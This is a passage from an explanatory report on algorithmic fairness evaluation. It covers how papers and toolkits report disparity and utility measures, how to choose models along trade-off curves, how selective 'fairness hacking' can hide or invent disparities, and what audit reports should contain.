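Most papers on reducing disparity report only one or two disparity measures. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers 341 papers, 324 of which included experiments. The papers used 109 different disparity measures in total, but the average paper used two, and 45% used only one.

Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025) give a more recent count in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, which covers 95 software engineering studies. They last updated their search in September 2025. The table shows how many papers used each measure.

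| Measure | Bias reduction, 324 papers | Software engineering, 95 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 136 (42%) | 25 (26%) |
| Difference in true positive rates | 91 (28%) | 24 (25%) |
| Ratio of selection rates | 60 (19%) | 13 (14%) |
| Both error rates combined | 51 (16%) | 26 (27%) |
| Difference in false positive rates | 38 (12%) | not listed |
| Difference in accuracy | 29 (9%) | not listed |

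The two columns don't show a trend, because the surveys cover different fields and used different rules for including papers. Both show that researchers rely heavily on selection rates, which are calculated without using outcomes. Measures that cover many thresholds are much rarer. Hort and colleagues list one paper that used the average gap in selection rates over all thresholds.

Most of the 324 papers compared only two groups, so choosing maximum, mean or total disparity did not change the ranking of models.

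Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 measures in 42 articles. Thirty-three require a decision threshold, and only one reflects the clinical benefit of decisions. Matos and colleagues think the field relies too much on thresholds and recommend comparing the area under each group's ROC curve. However, two groups can have the same area but different error rates at the threshold a hospital uses.

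The same review found that 48 of the 63 measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, which can be misleading. Matos and colleagues cite a well-known American model that used health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs. It underestimated the needs of black patients, who had less access to care. An analyst who compared its predictions with costs could have missed the problem.

Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 23 highly cited papers on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19, and found that none evaluated a fairness measure. Some compared the model's performance between sexes or races but didn't discuss what the differences meant for fairness. The review covers only two diseases and only leading journals.

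### How often does utility appear?

It is harder to establish how often papers report utility and disparity together. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) provides indirect evidence. It used a language model to search 2,610 papers from three conferences for utility measures. Among papers with binary classifiers, 61.3% of those at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, reported accuracy, as did 55.8% of those at ICML, a general machine learning conference. At CHIL, a health conference, only 33.6% reported accuracy, but 78.8% reported the area under the ROC curve. These percentages include papers that didn't measure disparity, and the language model may have misread some papers.

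Of the 308 papers in Hort and colleagues' survey that compared their method with a baseline, 254 used the original model. Only four used a classifier that gives everyone the same prediction, although this is the simplest way to check whether a method has reduced disparity by making the predictions useless. Another 13 used a random baseline, which is the idea behind Fairea.

Hort and colleagues recommend reporting at least two disparity measures and one utility measure, and repeating experiments at least ten times. They suggest choosing disparity measures of different types, because similar measures tend to be correlated and so add little information.

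### What software returns for three groups

Software can produce very different figures from the same predictions. In Fairlearn's toy dataset, described earlier, the selection rate is 0.75 in group a and 0.50 in groups b and c.

| Figure | Result | Value if groups are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest selection rate minus lowest | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lowest selection rate divided by highest | 0.67 | 1 |
| Mean distance from the average selection rate | 0.11 | 0 |
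| Selection rate of group c divided by that of group b | 1.00 | 1 |
| Equalized odds difference | 1.00 | 0 |

A result of 1.00 therefore means perfect equality in one row and the largest possible disparity in another.

Fairlearn offers both the difference and the ratio between the highest and lowest rates. According to Lightning AI's *Group Fairness* documentation, the evaluation library TorchMetrics returns only the ratio. Its output also identifies the groups with the highest and lowest rates, but doesn't include the rates of the groups in between.

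Holistic AI's *Metrics* lists differences and ratios of rates for yes-or-no classifiers, and a mean absolute deviation for classifiers with more than two categories. It also gives a "fair area" for each measure. For the mean absolute deviation, this area runs from 0 to 0.1.

Aequitas, an open-source audit toolkit, compares each group with a reference group. With group b as the reference, group a has a ratio of 1.50 and group c has a ratio of 1.00. With group a as the reference, groups b and c both have a ratio of 0.67.

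The order of the two groups can also affect whether a model passes. The Holistic AI library treats a ratio of selection rates from 0.8 to 1.2 as fair. Rates of 0.41 and 0.50 give a ratio of 0.82, which passes, but dividing the other way gives 1.22, which fails. An upper limit of 1.25 would avoid this, and the library uses that limit for the ratio of average scores.

An analyst can prevent arguments about the reference group by choosing it before seeing any results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a study of eight prediction tasks, does this for its ratios. On loan data, for example, it divides the selection rate of the lowest income quartile by that of the highest, which leaves out the middle half of borrowers.

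The default threshold can also have a large effect on the ratio of selection rates. TorchMetrics turns scores into decisions at 0.5 unless the user changes the setting. In the earlier example with perfectly accurate scores, this threshold selects 80% of group D and 40% of group E, for a ratio of 0.50. A lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay would use a threshold of 0.82 and select 60% of group D and 20% of group E. The ratio would fall to 0.33, while the difference would stay at 0.40.

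### Reporting utility and disparity together

The simplest way to report disparity and utility together is to give the change in each. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* subtracts the adjusted model's accuracy from the original model's and reports the loss alongside the disparity. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (2025) calculates the gain in fairness and the loss of performance for eight methods on five datasets. These figures depend on the original model, so a method can appear to lose little performance because the original model performed poorly.

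Most methods have a setting that controls how much accuracy they give up, so each can produce a series of models. A method's *trade-off curve* plots the best combinations of utility and disparity it can achieve. If the curves of two methods cross, neither method is better at every level of disparity.

Researchers therefore often pick one model from each curve. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2023), in *Fair Enough*, identify five ways of doing this in research on language processing:

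- the lowest loss
- the highest utility
- a visual judgement from the curve
- the best fairness within a limit on lost utility, or the best utility above a minimum level of fairness
- the shortest distance to an ideal point with perfect utility and fairness

If utility is accuracy and both scores run from 0 to 1, the distance to the ideal point is

√((1 − accuracy)² + (1 − fairness)²)

They tested several such rules on a dataset of online biographies. The models predicted which of 28 professions a person had. The four groups were defined by gender and whether the person's home country was wealthy. The fairness score is 100 if true positive rates are equal across groups. Models trained the ordinary way had an accuracy of about 82% and a fairness score of about 58. The table shows two versions of adversarial training, A-Adv and DAdv.

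| Selection rule | A-Adv accuracy | A-Adv fairness | DAdv accuracy | DAdv fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the ideal point | 69.7 | 78.8 | 68.1 | 79.5 |
| Fairest within 5 points of ordinary accuracy | 79.9 | 61.1 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Fairest at any accuracy | 37.9 | 99.0 | 61.8 | 88.6 |

For A-Adv, the models selected under the first two rules differ by 10 points in accuracy and 18 in fairness. Which method is better also depends on the rule. A-Adv comes slightly closer to the ideal point than DAdv (a distance of 0.37 against 0.38), but under the 5-point limit, DAdv's model is both more accurate and fairer. Each of the four methods tested came first under at least one of the seven rules. Some of these wins mean little, because the accuracy and fairness of the models in the first row varied by 5 to 8 points between runs.

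Choosing the fairest model regardless of accuracy can select a useless one. The model chosen this way for one method had a fairness score of 100.0 and an accuracy of 29.8%. Professors made up 29.9% of the training data, so this model probably labelled almost everyone a professor.

A less obvious weakness of the distance rule is that its result depends on where the analyst puts the ideal point. Han, Baldwin and Cohn set the ideal accuracy to 100% in the experiment but to 82%, roughly the best achieved, in an illustration. With 100%, the A-Adv model in the first row is closer to the ideal point (0.37) than the DAdv model in the last row (0.40). With 82%, the DAdv model is closer (0.23 against 0.24). The distance also gives a point of accuracy and a point of fairness equal weight, although a point of fairness is a very different amount when it measures maximum disparity than when it measures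 mean disparity.

A limit on lost accuracy is easier to explain and usually excludes useless models. It is less likely to exclude them when the original model is barely better than a uniform predictor, as on COMPAS. Choosing the limit also requires judgement. Tomar allows a loss of 1 point, while Han, Baldwin and Cohn try limits of 5 and 10 points.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn propose comparing the area under each method's trade-off curve, which avoids having to choose a single model. DAdv scores slightly higher than A-Adv, at 44.5 against 44.0. Because the full area also counts models that nobody would use, they suggest a partial area that covers only acceptable levels of utility or fairness.

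They also recommend publishing a confusion matrix for each group. For the biographies, this means 4 × 28 × 28 = 3,136 numbers, but a yes-or-no classifier with four groups needs only 16. A reader could use those 16 counts to calculate every rate in each group, any summary of the gaps and an approximate margin of error. The counts apply to only one threshold, so an organisation that might change its threshold would need to publish several sets.

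### Selective reporting

A developer can usually find a favourable figure because there are so many measures and groups to choose from. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes how an analyst can search for a convenient attribute while keeping the measure fixed, or for a convenient measure while keeping the attribute fixed. A company might use either method to hide a disparity, or a critic to create one.

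A simulation of the search over attributes used a classifier with 75% accuracy and 100 people, each with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes that were unrelated to the classifier's errors. About 50 of the attributes would still be expected to show a significant gap in error rates at the usual 5% level, and the largest gap would typically be close to 30 percentage points.

The usual correction is to make the test stricter as the number of attributes grows. Meding and Hagendorff applied this correction to a model that predicts patients' use of medical care, with 134 attributes. The table shows the gaps by race in percentage points.

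| Measure | Gap | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1 | −23.8 to −0.3 | −33.4 to 9.3 |
| Error rate | −6.4 | −10.1 to −2.7 | −13.1 to 0.4 |
| Selection rate | −8.4 | −11.8 to −5.0 | −14.6 to −2.2 |

After the correction, only the gap in selection rates is significant. But the correction also lets a developer hide a gap by testing many irrelevant attributes. If the analyst had planned to test only race, sex and age, the corrected interval for the gap in error rates would run from about −10.9 to −1.9, so that gap would still be significant. This supports another of Meding and Hagendorff's recommendations, which is to fix the list of attributes before looking at the data.

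Someone who searches over measures can find one that hides even a large disparity. In another simulation, the classifier's accuracy differed by 70 percentage points between two groups, yet three measures showed no significant gap. One was the average odds difference, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates. Suppose that half of each group has a positive outcome and that the classifier is right 95% of the time in one group and 25% in the other, for both outcomes. The first group's true positive rate is then 70 points higher and its false positive rate 70 points lower, so the two gaps average to zero.

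| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.95 | 0.25 | +0.70 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.75 | −0.70 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The two gaps in error rates cancel, so the average odds difference is zero. The gap in selection rates is also zero. The third measure, the gap in base rates, doesn't depend on the classifier. Average odds and its variants were the most common measures in Nepomuceno and Petrillo's survey, so it matters whether an author takes the absolute values of the gaps before averaging them.

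Statistical corrections can't solve this problem, because the measures quantify different things. Meding and Hagendorff recommend choosing a measure, justifying it, and registering the plan before the analysis. They hesitate to recommend reporting every measure, since contradictory results can make any disparity seem a matter of opinion. If authors report them all, they should explain why they dismiss some results.

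Meding and Hagendorff wrote in 2023 that no standard fairness package calculated confidence intervals by default. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Fairlearn now supports bootstrap intervals, but the examples in Fairlearn's guide to common measures still return a single number.

### A standard for audit reports

Tomar proposes nine items that every report should contain when an audit compares several methods and some people's group is unknown.

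| Item | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidate set | Every method the audit could have recommended |
| 2. Criterion and margin | The selection rule, the accepted loss of accuracy and how the audit breaks ties |
| 3. Equivalence | Which methods produced identical predictions |
| 4. Seed variation | How much the results change when the audit is rerun with complete labels |
| 5. Label availability | How many people have a recorded group |
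| 6. Missing labels | Whether some groups' labels are missing more often |
| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex, beside those for each attribute |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The lowest group accuracy, beside the accuracy for everyone |
| 9. Worst group | Which group it is, and how often that changes between runs |

Item 8 would have revealed the levelling down in Tomar's experiments, and item 4 would have shown that many apparent effects were no larger than the differences between reruns. Most of this information takes little work to produce, since an auditor needs only a rerun, a record of the missing labels and a few extra calculations on existing data.

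New York City law already requires some of these items. Published bias audits of automated hiring tools must include impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, and must state how many people's group is unknown. Auditors may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. None of the required items measures utility, so a tool that chose applicants at random could do very well. Tomar knows of no existing standard that covers items 3, 4 and 9.

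Tomar's proposed list of nine items leaves out the decision threshold and a confidence interval for each group's figures, both of which can change how a reader interprets a disparity. Tomar also hasn't tested the list with regulators or the other readers it is meant for.

### Practitioners and the public

Some development teams don't measure disparity at all. One participant in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, said they had "No metrics... only accuracy". Others inferred fairness from overall accuracy, F1 scores or confusion matrices. The study lists seven participants as examples of this approach and four as examples of little or no formal evaluation, with some overlap. Another participant described using ratios of selection rates and calibration by group, and plotting fairness against accuracy in Fairlearn.

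Some of the interviewed teams rely on overall accuracy, even though it can hide large gaps between groups. The interviews don't show how common this is, because the named participants are only examples.

Practitioners may also choose different remedies from those in papers. Hort and colleagues cite interviews by Holstein and colleagues in which the most common response to a disparity was to collect more training data. One interviewee wondered whether it was fair to target particular groups for data collection.

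Asking the people affected could help in choosing a measure, and Meding and Hagendorff mention giving them priority. Hort and colleagues describe research that asked users whether a model's inputs were fair, and a method that lets stakeholders judge whether two individuals should get the same treatment. These answers concern inputs and individuals, so they don't show whether people would object more to unequal selection rates or to unequal error rates, or how much accuracy they would give up to reduce either gap.
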